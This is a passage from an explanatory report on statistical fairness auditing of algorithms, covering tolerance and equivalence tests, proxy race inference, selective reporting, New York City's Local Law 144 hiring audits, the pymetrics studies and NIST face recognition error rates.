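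### Setting a tolerance

A risk assessor needs to know whether a gap is acceptable, which a test for a gap of exactly zero can't show. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) instead starts from a tolerance, the largest gap that an organisation or regulator will accept. It uses different tests to certify that a gap exceeds the tolerance and to screen for possible violations.

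The certification test starts from the assumption that the gap is within the tolerance and rejects this only on strong evidence. It weights each person in the data, using the most nearly equal weights that bring the gap within the tolerance. The more unequal these weights are, the stronger the evidence of a violation, meaning a true gap above the tolerance. In large samples, the test wrongly declares a violation 5% of the time if the true gap is exactly at the tolerance, and almost never if it is clearly smaller.

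Screening suits early checks, when missing a problem is worse than investigating a false alarm. The screening tests randomly split a group's members into two halves and pair members across the halves. The differences within pairs give a baseline statistic. The sums of the pairs measure how far the group is from the tolerance, and the tests add this measure to the baseline only when it clearly indicates a violation. With the paper's settings, the more sensitive version raises a false alarm about 12.6% of the time when the gap is exactly at the tolerance.

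Tang and colleagues simulated audits of 26 groups with about 38 people each, using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. When every group was exactly at the limit, the certification test wrongly flagged at least one group in 5% of audits, while the more sensitive screening test wrongly flagged at least one in 90%. When every group exceeded the limit by 0.2 standard deviations, the certification test detected 12% of the violations and the screening test detected 46%.

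Some of the screening alarms are due only to chance. The baseline compares two random halves of the same group, so it contains no information about how that group differs from others, yet it triggers alarms 5% of the time even when there is no gap. The paper's large-sample formulas imply that it is simpler and more effective to run the certification test at a looser level of 12.6%. For a violation that the certification test would normally detect half the time, the sensitive screening test would detect it about 62% of the time and the looser certification test about 69%. The looser certification test would have the same false alarm rate as the screening test at the limit and fewer false alarms below it.

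The team also applied its tests to COMPAS, the reoffending score discussed earlier. Using the certification test, it found with 90% confidence that precision was at least 2.5 points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. That is enough to certify a violation if the tolerance is one point, but not if it is three. The calculation treats the precision for white defendants as exact, although it comes from only about 850 flagged people. Allowing for that uncertainty reduces the lower bound to about 1.3 points at 90% confidence and 0.6 at 95%, so the paper's claim to certify a one-point violation at the 95% level fails.

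Neither test can show that a gap is small enough to accept. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, issues a "certificate of fairness" whenever a test finds no significant gap. Under that rule, the tool that shortlisted 25 of 50 men and 19 of 50 women would probably earn a certificate. A developer could get a certificate more easily by testing fewer people.

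Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, reverse the burden of proof with an equivalence test, a method from drug regulation. Its null hypothesis is that the gap is at or beyond the tolerance. A model passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval is within the tolerance and fails only if the whole interval is outside it. Any other result counts as insufficient information.

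With a tolerance of 10 points, the tests with 50 and 500 people per group give insufficient information, since their 90% intervals run from −4 to 28 points and from 7 to 17 points. The test with 100,000 people per group passes. Passing takes a lot of data. If both groups have a selection rate of 50%, a test needs about 1,700 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the rates are within five points of each other.

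| Test | What it presumes | Error it controls | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size-adaptive test | No gap | Reporting a gap where none exists | Checking whether a gap could be chance |
| Certification | Gap within tolerance | Wrongly declaring a violation | Enforcement or a public finding of fault |
| Screening | Gap within tolerance, with looser control | Fewer missed violations, but no fixed limit on them | Listing possible harms |
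| Equivalence | Gap at or beyond tolerance | Wrongly passing a model | Deciding that a risk is acceptable |

An assessor can use screening early in a risk assessment but needs an equivalence test for the final judgment of acceptability. If the result is "insufficient information", the assessor should use the upper end of the interval in the estimate of harm. Tests that use a tolerance don't determine how large it should be, which depends on the severity of the harm.

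### When the standard formula fails

Tests based on regression also need a valid standard error, and Huang and Hooker argue that audits of pricing algorithms often use the wrong one. The textbook formula assumes that prices scatter randomly around the regression line, but a pricing algorithm usually gives the same customer the same price. The scatter arises because the auditor's equation is simpler than the pricing rule, and it may be larger in some neighbourhoods than in others.

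In a test on quotes from 34 car insurers across 923 Illinois postal areas, a formula that allows for uneven scatter gave standard errors between 0.69 and 1.78 times the textbook values. Because the textbook values can be too large or too small, an auditor can't correct them by adding a safety margin.

The effect was larger in a test for proxy discrimination, which occurs when a rating factor partly stands in for race. The auditor runs one regression of price on an area's insurance risk, then another that also includes whether most residents are not white. If the coefficient on risk changes by an amount d, risk was picking up some of the influence of race. The variance of that change is

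Var(d) = Var(first estimate) + Var(second estimate) − 2 × Cov(first, second).

Standard practice leaves out the covariance term, as if the estimates came from separate data. They come from the same prices and move closely together, so leaving it out makes the variance far too large. Including the term cut the standard error by 92% on average. For one insurer, Farmers Automobile, z rose from 1.07 to 12.59. The change in the coefficient was significant at none of the 34 insurers under the usual formula and at all 34 under the corrected one. At 16 of them, the coefficient also changed by more than 10%, the minimum for flagging an insurer.

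All 34 insurers also failed an equivalence test on price. For a similar level of risk, premiums were $34 to $158 a year higher in areas where most residents were not white. The insurers with the smallest gaps were within the tolerance for the price ratio but exceeded the $18.51 tolerance for the dollar difference, so their result depended on which tolerance was used.

This is good evidence against the usual formula but weaker evidence about the insurers. The quotes are for one type of driver, the regression controls for only two factors, and the industry disputes the risk data. The corrected formula also treats postal areas as independent, but neighbouring areas may share a pricing territory, which would make the true uncertainty larger.

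### Inferring missing group labels

Many organisations don't know the race of the people they make decisions about. US lenders generally may not collect it for loans other than mortgages, so regulators have inferred it from names and addresses, notably in car-loan cases that began in 2013. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give its formula for the probability that a person with surname s who lives in area g belongs to group r:

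P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / (the sum of the same product over all groups)

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the group's whole population that lives in the area. Suppose, in a made-up example with only two groups, that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. The area has 3 in every 10,000 of the country's Black people and 1 in every 10,000 of its white people. The products are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the probability that the person is Black is 1.2 / 1.8, or 67%. If the tester labels everyone with this surname and area as Black, a third of the labels will be wrong.

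Such errors tend to mix people from different groups together. Xin and colleagues compared inferred labels with self-reported race for 1.85 million North Carolina voters, using a version of the method that also considers first names. Of the people it labelled Black, 74% said they were Black, as did 11% of those it labelled white.

These shares could be enough to hide adverse impact. Suppose a tool selects 38% of Black applicants and 50% of everyone else, and the labelling errors are unrelated to who gets selected. The measured rates would be about 41% for people labelled Black and 49% for people labelled white. The impact ratio would rise from 0.76 to 0.84, enough to pass the four-fifths rule. Detecting the smaller gap would also take about 2.5 times as many people.

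In practice, errors in inferred race are often related to the outcome, and they can then make a gap look larger. When Xin and colleagues matched the voters to car insurance prices, Black voters' prices were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' by self-reported race, but $3.42 higher by inferred race. The method is more likely to label people Black if they live in areas with many Black residents, and those areas had higher prices. Prices in this dataset depended only on postal area, age and sex, so the effect is probably at its strongest here. In other data the errors shrink the gap. *STRATA* (2025), a paper on a newer inference model, cites research on small-business lending in which proxy errors biased the measured approval gaps by up to 43%.

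Errors in inferred race labels also differ by sex, which matters for tests that compare groups defined by both race and sex. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, used voter records from six US states and found that inferred labels were correct for 65% of Asian men but 55% of Asian women. The main cause the study identified was women taking the surname of a husband of another race. The study also looked at Hispanic women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared the new one. Using these women's earlier surnames raised accuracy from 11% to 51%.

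Dasanaike also derived a formula for the resulting bias, which depends on how common such surnames are in the group, how much they lower the inferred probability, and how much these women's outcomes differ from those of other women in the group. If 13% of the women have such a surname, their average probability of being placed in the right group is 0.15 instead of 0.60, and their selection rate differs from that of the other women by 10 points, the estimated rate for the whole group will be off by about one point. That error is acceptable when looking for a gap of 12 points, but too large when testing against a tolerance of one or two.

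Other errors come from gaps in the reference data. For the about 10% of people in the US whose surnames are missing from the census table, the method starts from the national racial mix, according to *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026). Researchers mostly use the method in the US because few other countries publish the name and location tables it needs, according to *ℓBISG* (2026).

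Testers can reduce the errors from guessing race by using the estimated probabilities instead of assigning each person a single label, but this still requires assumptions about how names and addresses relate to the outcome. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) considers leaving out the address, which makes the assumptions easier to meet but provides less information about race. A more cautious option is to calculate the smallest and largest gaps that fit the available data, which could also be done where New York hiring audits lack group labels. The most useful check is to collect self-reported race from a sample of the organisation's own applicants and measure the errors directly.

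### Selective reporting and evasive developers

A developer who can choose which result to publish can make a failing tool pass. Suppose the tool's true selection rates are 50% for one group and 38% for another. A test on 50 people per group will show an impact ratio of at least 0.8 roughly 40% of the time. If the developer runs five such tests on different samples, the chance that at least one passes is over 90%. With 500 people per group in each test, that chance is still about 74%. The developer could also try several fairness measures, definitions of the groups or versions of the model. Every published number would be accurate, but readers would have no way of knowing about the unpublished results.

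Ferrara and colleagues warn that their own method could be misused in this way, and urge testers to report every measure they tried. Huang and Hooker want the auditor to fix not just the fairness measure before seeing the data, but also:

- the tolerance and the significance level
- the protected characteristic, and how the auditor will infer it if labels are missing
- the factors that may legitimately explain a difference
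- the standard error formula, the sample and its size

The auditor then collects all the quotes within a short period, records the model version and stores the data with a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes. This prevents many after-the-fact choices, but a developer could still run the tests privately first and commit only to a plan that it knows the model will pass. The plan can also be lenient, for example by treating a biased performance review as a legitimate factor. A risk assessor may also learn little about one model version from a result for the previous one.

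A developer might also give an auditor different answers from those it gives customers. Ajarra and Basu (2026) design an audit for this situation in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*. The auditor chooses the most informative profiles from a pool, one query at a time, and compares the model's answers across groups. The model's owner can follow the auditor's running estimate and falsify answers to hide a disparity. With more queries, the method can still estimate the gap as long as the chance of falsifying any given answer stays below one half, the point at which a yes-or-no answer gives the auditor no information.

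A dishonest owner can ignore that limit. If it recognises the auditor's account, it can send every query to a separate, fairer model. Asking more questions doesn't solve this, and an auditor who collects enough answers may be able to copy the confidential model. Ajarra and Basu reduce this risk by having the auditor learn only about differences between groups. The auditor could expose a substitute model by comparing the audit answers with decisions that real applicants received, but would need to get those decisions from a source the owner doesn't control, such as the applicants themselves.

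## Audits that compare selection rates in hiring

A law can limit selective reporting by making every employer publish the same figures. New York City tried this with Local Law 144 of 2021, which covers software that screens job applicants and candidates for promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The audits use simple arithmetic, but their results depend heavily on which applicants the auditor counts and how the auditor combines them.

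### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's AI hiring law applies to tools built with machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in employment decisions. The city's rules define this phrase narrowly. According to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other judgments. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, so one whose recruiters treat a score as one factor among several may conclude that it needs no audit.

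An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. Each violation can cost up to $1,500 a day. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, whose *Auditing the Audits* (2025) is the most thorough study of the law's results, describe what the auditor has to calculate:

1. Group the applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by each combination of the two, using the categories from a federal reporting form.
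2. If the tool advances or rejects people, calculate each group's selection rate. If it gives them scores, calculate each group's "scoring rate", which is the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample.
3. Divide each rate by that of the most selected group to get the impact ratio.
4. State how many applicants the calculation leaves out because their sex or race is unknown.

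The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

The median is a convenient cut-off, but few employers use it to pick candidates. Suppose the scores of two equally large groups follow the same bell curve, except that one group's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. About 55% of the higher-scoring group and 45% of the other score above the overall median, so the published audit would report an impact ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 10% of applicants, it will interview about 12.2% of the higher-scoring group and 7.8% of the other, a ratio of 0.64 that the audit would not include.

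The rules also let auditors use historical data, meaning records of real candidates, and pool records from several employers that use the same tool. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, auditors can use test data, which the rules define only as data that isn't historical. An employer can therefore publish an audit that includes none of its own applicants.

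Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.3 would comply as long as it published the figure and met the law's other requirements.

### The four-fifths rule and discrimination law

Readers of these audits usually borrow a pass mark from the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies set out in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the main federal agency that handles workplace discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

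Failing the four-fifths rule is evidence of adverse impact. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) notes that such evidence can be enough to open an investigation and can carry weight in court, but doesn't by itself make an employer's conduct illegal. The legal outcome then depends largely on whether the tool serves a real business need and whether a less discriminatory one would serve it as well.

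| | Question | Consequence of a ratio below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 audit | What are the rates and ratios? | None, as long as the employer publishes it |
| Four-fifths rule | Is the gap large enough to look into? | Agencies may treat it as evidence of adverse impact |
| Discrimination claim | Does the practice create an unjustified barrier? | Possible liability, depending on the justification and the alternatives |

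New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection checks whether employers have carried out and published their audits, while the city's Commission on Human Rights enforces its discrimination law. Applicants can also sue, and some have sued the software company Workday.

The federal part of this system has become less certain. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking the disparate impact doctrine, on which the four-fifths rule depends. When Bommasani and colleagues wrote, it was unclear how a 2025 executive order on the doctrine would change employment policy.

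### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. The search took hundreds of hours because the city kept no central list and employers posted their reports in different places. Some employers later posted a new report at the same web address, which erased the earlier results. The team found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires an audit every year.

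The collection covers about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, but more than 98% of them use applicant tracking software, which often includes automated screening, according to an industry report. Outsiders can't tell how many of the missing companies are breaking the law and how many have decided that it doesn't apply to them, a problem that an earlier study by Wright and colleagues called "null compliance". The published audits may also overrepresent employers with good results, since an employer that dislikes its numbers has a reason to decide that its tool falls outside the law.

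Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with Wright and colleagues' finding that 96% of the ratios in 13 reports were above 0.8, because a full audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and fourteen for their combinations. If 4% of ratios are low and these are spread randomly across audits, about 61% of full audits will contain at least one low ratio.

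Some low ratios will also be due to chance, because the law requires no significance test. If a tool had the same underlying selection rate of 50% for fourteen groups of 200 people each, about 60% of audits would still show a ratio below 0.8 for at least one group. The 53% is therefore weak evidence about how many tools disadvantage anyone. The pattern of the low ratios is more informative. None came from comparisons by sex alone. When Gerchick and colleagues looked separately at the results for each kind of grouping, 23% included a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of those cases, a non-white group had a rate less than four-fifths of a white group's. The remaining cases showed no clear pattern.

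Auditors didn't always calculate the ratio in the same way. It is defined as a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so it cannot exceed 1. Yet 54% of audits reported at least one ratio above 1, because the auditor had divided by a different group's rate. This can make a low ratio look acceptable. If three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 42%, the third group's ratio is 0.70, but an auditor who divides by the middle group's rate will report 0.84.

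A "selection" can also be bad for the applicant, as in the collection's audits of a plagiarism detector and an image analysis tool from HackerRank. Suppose a detector flags 4% of one group and 2% of another. The group flagged more often has the higher "selection rate" and a ratio of 1, while the group that fared better has a ratio of 0.5. Comparing the shares of people who were not flagged gives 0.96 / 0.98 = 0.98, and the gap almost vanishes. Gerchick and colleagues left these tools out of their analysis of ratios.

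The data behind the audits raise more serious doubts. About 75% of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and 9% didn't make the source clear. In one audit, the test data were scores from a random number generator. These scores are unrelated to how the tool treats anyone, and with enough of them every group's scoring rate will be close to 50%. Another set of test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

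Historical data come from real applicants, but often from unknown employers. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue contained some identical results, apparently from the same underlying analysis. Pooling data from several employers, which the rules allow, might explain this. But a job applicant reading Burlington's report could not tell how much of it concerned Burlington. In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not identify the job for which the employer used the tool.

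Some companies drew confident conclusions despite these gaps. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when most applicants' group labels were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on any point.

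### How missing group labels widen the range

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The auditor leaves them out of the ratios, although the tool screened them too.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move if the missing labels became known. Take a group with *a* labelled applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and let *x* be the number of applicants without labels. If all *x* belong to this group, its selection rate must lie between

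s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x).

The lower limit is the selection rate if the tool rejected every unlabelled applicant, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the highest selection rate of any group gives the range for the impact ratio.

Suppose an audit covers 1,000 labelled applicants. The tool selected 90 of the 200 Black applicants, or 45%, and 250 of the 500 white applicants, or 50%, the highest rate of any group. The reported impact ratio for Black applicants is 45% divided by 50%, or 0.90. Another 100 applicants have no label.

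| Assumption about the 100 unlabelled applicants | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All are Black | 90/300 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60 | 190/300 ÷ 0.50 = 1.27 |
| 20 are Black, the same share as among labelled applicants | 90/220 ÷ 0.50 = 0.82 | 110/220 ÷ 0.50 = 1.00 |

In the real audits that reported the number of unlabelled applicants, 70% of impact ratios had a lower limit below 0.8 under the extreme assumption in the table's top row. This fell to 28% under the milder assumption that unlabelled applicants have the same mix of groups as labelled ones. The team preferred the extreme assumption because it requires no guess about who withholds their race, and because research on employment data suggests that people who withhold it rarely resemble those who report it.

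Neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools have adverse impact. Even the milder version assumes that the tool rejected every unlabelled member of the group, which is very unlikely. But the results show that when the reported ratio is 0.9, a true ratio below 0.8 is often still possible.

An auditor could narrow the range by using the number of unlabelled applicants the tool selected, which the employer already has. If the tool selected 50 of the 100 in this example, the ratio is lowest if only the 50 rejected applicants are Black (90/250 ÷ 0.50 = 0.72) and highest if only the 50 selected applicants are (1.12). Both figures assume that the white selection rate stays at 50%. If the 50 selected applicants were all white, that rate would rise to 54.5% and the lowest ratio would fall to 0.66. Local Law 144 doesn't require auditors to report selection rates for unlabelled applicants, but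 Gerchick and colleagues recommend it.

### How the city has enforced the law

When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in June 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective".

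DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received few of them, only two according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling the city's 311 hotline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt's summary of the review for the consultancy DCI, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. A more basic problem is that applicants don't know to complain when an employer hides its use of a tool.

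DCWP had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. DCWP had made little use of its own investigation procedures or of the city's technology office. The 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell University researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so all of them had published something, and DCWP could not use the check to find employers that had published nothing.

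DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult technical experts, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. DCI has a commercial interest here because it conducts Local Law 144 audits, including those with the identical HireVue results.

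The department has since changed direction. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in January 2026. In October, he set out an AI strategy that stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The law firm WilmerHale's November alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), describes a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division at the department. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities, alongside pricing and subscriptions, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

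New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect the city's own employees. It leaves the requirements of Local Law 144 unchanged, so stricter enforcement would produce more audits that use the same permitted data, median cut-off and pooling.

### The pymetrics studies

Pooling matters most when one vendor serves many employers. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from one such vendor, pymetrics, covering 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information before publication but could not veto their findings.

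Applicants to these positions play 12 or 16 short online games, which measure traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a position, pymetrics uses the game results of at least 50 current employees in that role as examples of a good match and compares them with random profiles from its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5. On average it recommends 58% of applicants for a position. Employers usually reject the others without a human looking at their applications.

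The researchers first pooled all the applications. Recommendation rates were 58.3% for white applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and every group passed the four-fifths rule. They then separately tested each position for which enough applicants had reported their race. They identified adverse impact by combining the four-fifths rule with a z-test and applying the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

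| Group | Pooled selection rate | Impact ratio averaged over positions | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.87 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.84 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.92 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 0.96 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

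About 26% of all applications from Black applicants went to the 82 positions with adverse impact against them, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one. The gaps in these positions were well past the threshold for adverse impact. If the models had recommended Black applicants there at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications would have succeeded, or about 29%. This somewhat overstates the typical disadvantage, because part of the top group's lead in any one position is due to chance. Even white applicants, who had the highest rate overall, averaged only 0.96 times the rate of the top group in each position.

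Gaps between men and women were rare, with adverse impact against women in under 2% of positions. Analysis by race and sex together showed adverse impact against Black women in only 8.5% of the positions tested, but those positions received 44% of Black women's applications.

Two earlier studies had reached more favorable conclusions about pymetrics, and both can be correct. In a 2023 analysis, the company's own researchers, Kassir and colleagues, compared selection rates across all applications together and found no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled applications this way. In a 2021 audit funded by pymetrics, Christo Wilson, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues inspected seven models and confirmed that the company's training process constrained the models to avoid adverse impact. The audit tested whether pymetrics built models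 the way it said it did, but didn't measure how the models later treated real applicants across hundreds of positions.

The new study also has a large gap in its data, with race missing for about 60% of applicants. If all of those applicants were Black, the formula from Gerchick and colleagues would only narrow the pooled selection rate for Black applicants to between about 3% and 97%. Some of the labels are missing because employers chose not to let pymetrics collect them. These omissions are less likely to distort comparisons within the positions that do have data, but the findings may not apply to the employers that opted out.

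Bommasani and colleagues think their count is too low, because they could not test positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race. Bias is also hard to detect in positions just above that limit, since with 30 people in each of two groups, a test can reliably find only gaps of about 35 percentage points or more. The study covers a single vendor whose games differ from résumé screening, so its 10.6% is not an estimate for hiring tools in general.

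### How pooling hides a gap

A made-up example with two positions shows how a pooled ratio can look perfect while both positions have a problem:

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse supervisor | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 for Black applicants |
| Sales assistant | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 for white applicants |
| Both positions | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.0 |

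A Black applicant for the supervisor's job does not benefit if the other model selects Black applicants for sales assistant at a higher rate. Bommasani and colleagues make the same point with the example of a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. They argue that US guidelines call for a separate analysis of each job because the guidelines are meant to identify discrimination by a particular employer. The city's guidance on Local Law 144, by contrast, appears to be that auditors should combine a vendor's data from all its clients. An auditor who combined the pymetrics records this way would have published the reassuring ratio of 0.90.

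In the pymetrics data, opposite gaps explain little of the difference because few positions showed adverse impact against white applicants, and dilution explains more. The 11,513 lost recommendations equal 7.5% of all applications from Black applicants, while the pooled gap between Black and white applicants was 5.8 points. These figures use different comparison groups, but they suggest that a severe gap in about a quarter of the applications could have produced the entire pooled gap, which looks mild.

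Pooling positions can also create a gap in selection rates that no individual position has. Suppose the model for one position selects 20% of every group and the model for another selects 60%. If 800 Black and 200 white applicants apply for the first position, and 200 Black and 800 white applicants apply for the second, the pooled rates are 28% and 52%. The impact ratio is 0.54, although each model selects both groups at the same rate. The pooled gap is still worth investigating, because the employer may be steering Black applicants towards the more competitive job, but it isn't evidence of bias in either model.

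Many positions attract too few applicants for a separate test to detect anything but an enormous gap. An auditor can instead compare the groups within each position and average the results, which keeps the larger sample without mixing different jobs. For Black applicants to pymetrics positions, the average ratio was 0.84, closer to the four-fifths limit than the pooled ratio of 0.90. Opposite gaps can still cancel out in an average, so the auditor should also publish the spread across positions.

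Even when calculated separately for each position, selection-rate ratios don't show what happens to one person across several applications. Among pymetrics applicants who tried for four positions, 10% received no recommendations. If each model had rejected 42% of people independently, about 3% would have received none. Some employers shared the same model, and the others used models that reused the same stored game results for almost a year. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of them, so nobody was a poor match for every job.

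### Selection rates, qualifications and validity

The main argument for auditing selection rates is that almost any employer can do it. The audit needs group labels but no outcome labels, so the employer doesn't have to wait a year to see how new staff perform or rely on managers' ratings of them. If auditors used the same definitions, regulators could compare tools and track them from year to year. The audit doesn't include information about applicants' quality, but US practice doesn't require that information to open an investigation.

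The strongest objection is that a useless or unfair tool can produce equal selection rates. A program that picked applicants by lottery would have an impact ratio close to 1 in any large sample, as the audit with randomly generated scores illustrates. Equal rates can also hide worse treatment of qualified applicants in one group. Suppose 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men are qualified for a job, and a tool shortlists 40 of each. The ratio is 1.0, but at least 20 qualified women are left out, while every qualified man could be shortlisted.

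Unequal selection rates don't prove that a tool is unfair. If a hospital needs nurses with a particular licence and a smaller share of applicants from one group hold it, an accurate check of licences will produce a low impact ratio. Burrows writes that, under civil rights law, the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. An employer with a low ratio therefore needs evidence that the tool is valid, meaning that its scores are related to doing the job well. Comparing only applicants who meet the stated requirements can help, if those requirements are really necessary for the job.

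Bommasani and colleagues could not measure how well pymetrics' models predicted performance, or whether the people rejected everywhere would have been good employees. This is a serious omission because the models were trained to tell current staff from random profiles. A model trained this way learns who resembles the staff, and that resemblance may not predict good work.

A selection-rate audit of a single hiring step can miss a disparity that builds up over several steps. Suppose an employer uses a résumé screener, an online test and a video assessment in turn, and each has an impact ratio of 0.9 for the same group. Each tool passes the four-fifths rule, but the combined ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, which fails it. Local Law 144 also does not require audits to cover age, disability or pregnancy, so an employer with excellent published ratios may never have checked whether its timed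 games screen out applicants with a motor impairment.

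## Tests that compare errors against recorded outcomes

A selection-rate audit can't show whether a tool rejected the right people. An error-rate test can, if reliable outcome labels exist, because it checks past predictions against what happened afterwards. The tester works through four steps:

1. Collect past cases with outcome labels, leaving out any that the developers used to train the model.
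2. Give the model only the facts that were available at the time of each decision, and apply the threshold that staff use.
3. Compare each prediction with the outcome label.
4. Calculate the error rates for each group, with confidence intervals.

The calculation is the same in every field, but some labels are much more reliable than others. A tester can usually find out whether two photographs show the same person. There is no comparably definite record of medical need, so developers substitute a measure such as spending. When a lender refuses a loan, there is no repayment to record.

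### Face recognition

The simplest face recognition task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person. The algorithm gives the pair a similarity score, and a score above a set threshold counts as a match. A false match occurs when photos of two different people score above the threshold.

*FRTE Demographics* explains how NIST, the US standards agency, compares false match rates across demographic groups. NIST pairs high-quality portraits of different people who share the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, then calculates the rate for each of 50 groups. Pairing similar people makes the test demanding. Algorithms rarely confuse people from different parts of the world, so random pairs would hide most of the problem.

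NIST's first large demographic study, in 2019, used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from government databases. Many algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Large gaps remain. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a NIST scientist, reports how often one algorithm falsely matched two men aged 20 to 35. The rate was about one in 24,000 comparisons when both men were born in Poland, one in 3,700 when both were born in India, and one in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana.

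The opposite error, failing to match two photos of one person, has different causes. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a badly adjusted camera can photograph very tall or short people at an angle. Better photography reduces these errors, but NIST finds that false match rates differ between groups even with high-quality portraits. One possible cause is that a group was under-represented in the algorithm's training images.

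Police usually search for one face among many, which multiplies the chances of a false match. If the algorithm compares the face with N photos one at a time, and each comparison has the same false match rate (FMR), then

P(at least one false match) = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

With 10,000 photos and a false match rate of one in a million, 1% of searches for someone who isn't in the database will return a wrong person. If the photos are of a group whose false match rate is 15 times higher, about 14% of searches will. Some search algorithms don't compare against each photo independently, so they need separate tests. In one such test in Grother's talk, the threshold had a nominal false positive rate of 1 in 500 searches, but the actual rate was 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

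Even these labels contain some mistakes. In a database of 12 million mugshots, some apparent false matches are two photos of one person whom police recorded under two identities. Counting these as errors makes an algorithm's measured false match rate higher than its true rate.

### The test of the UK police search

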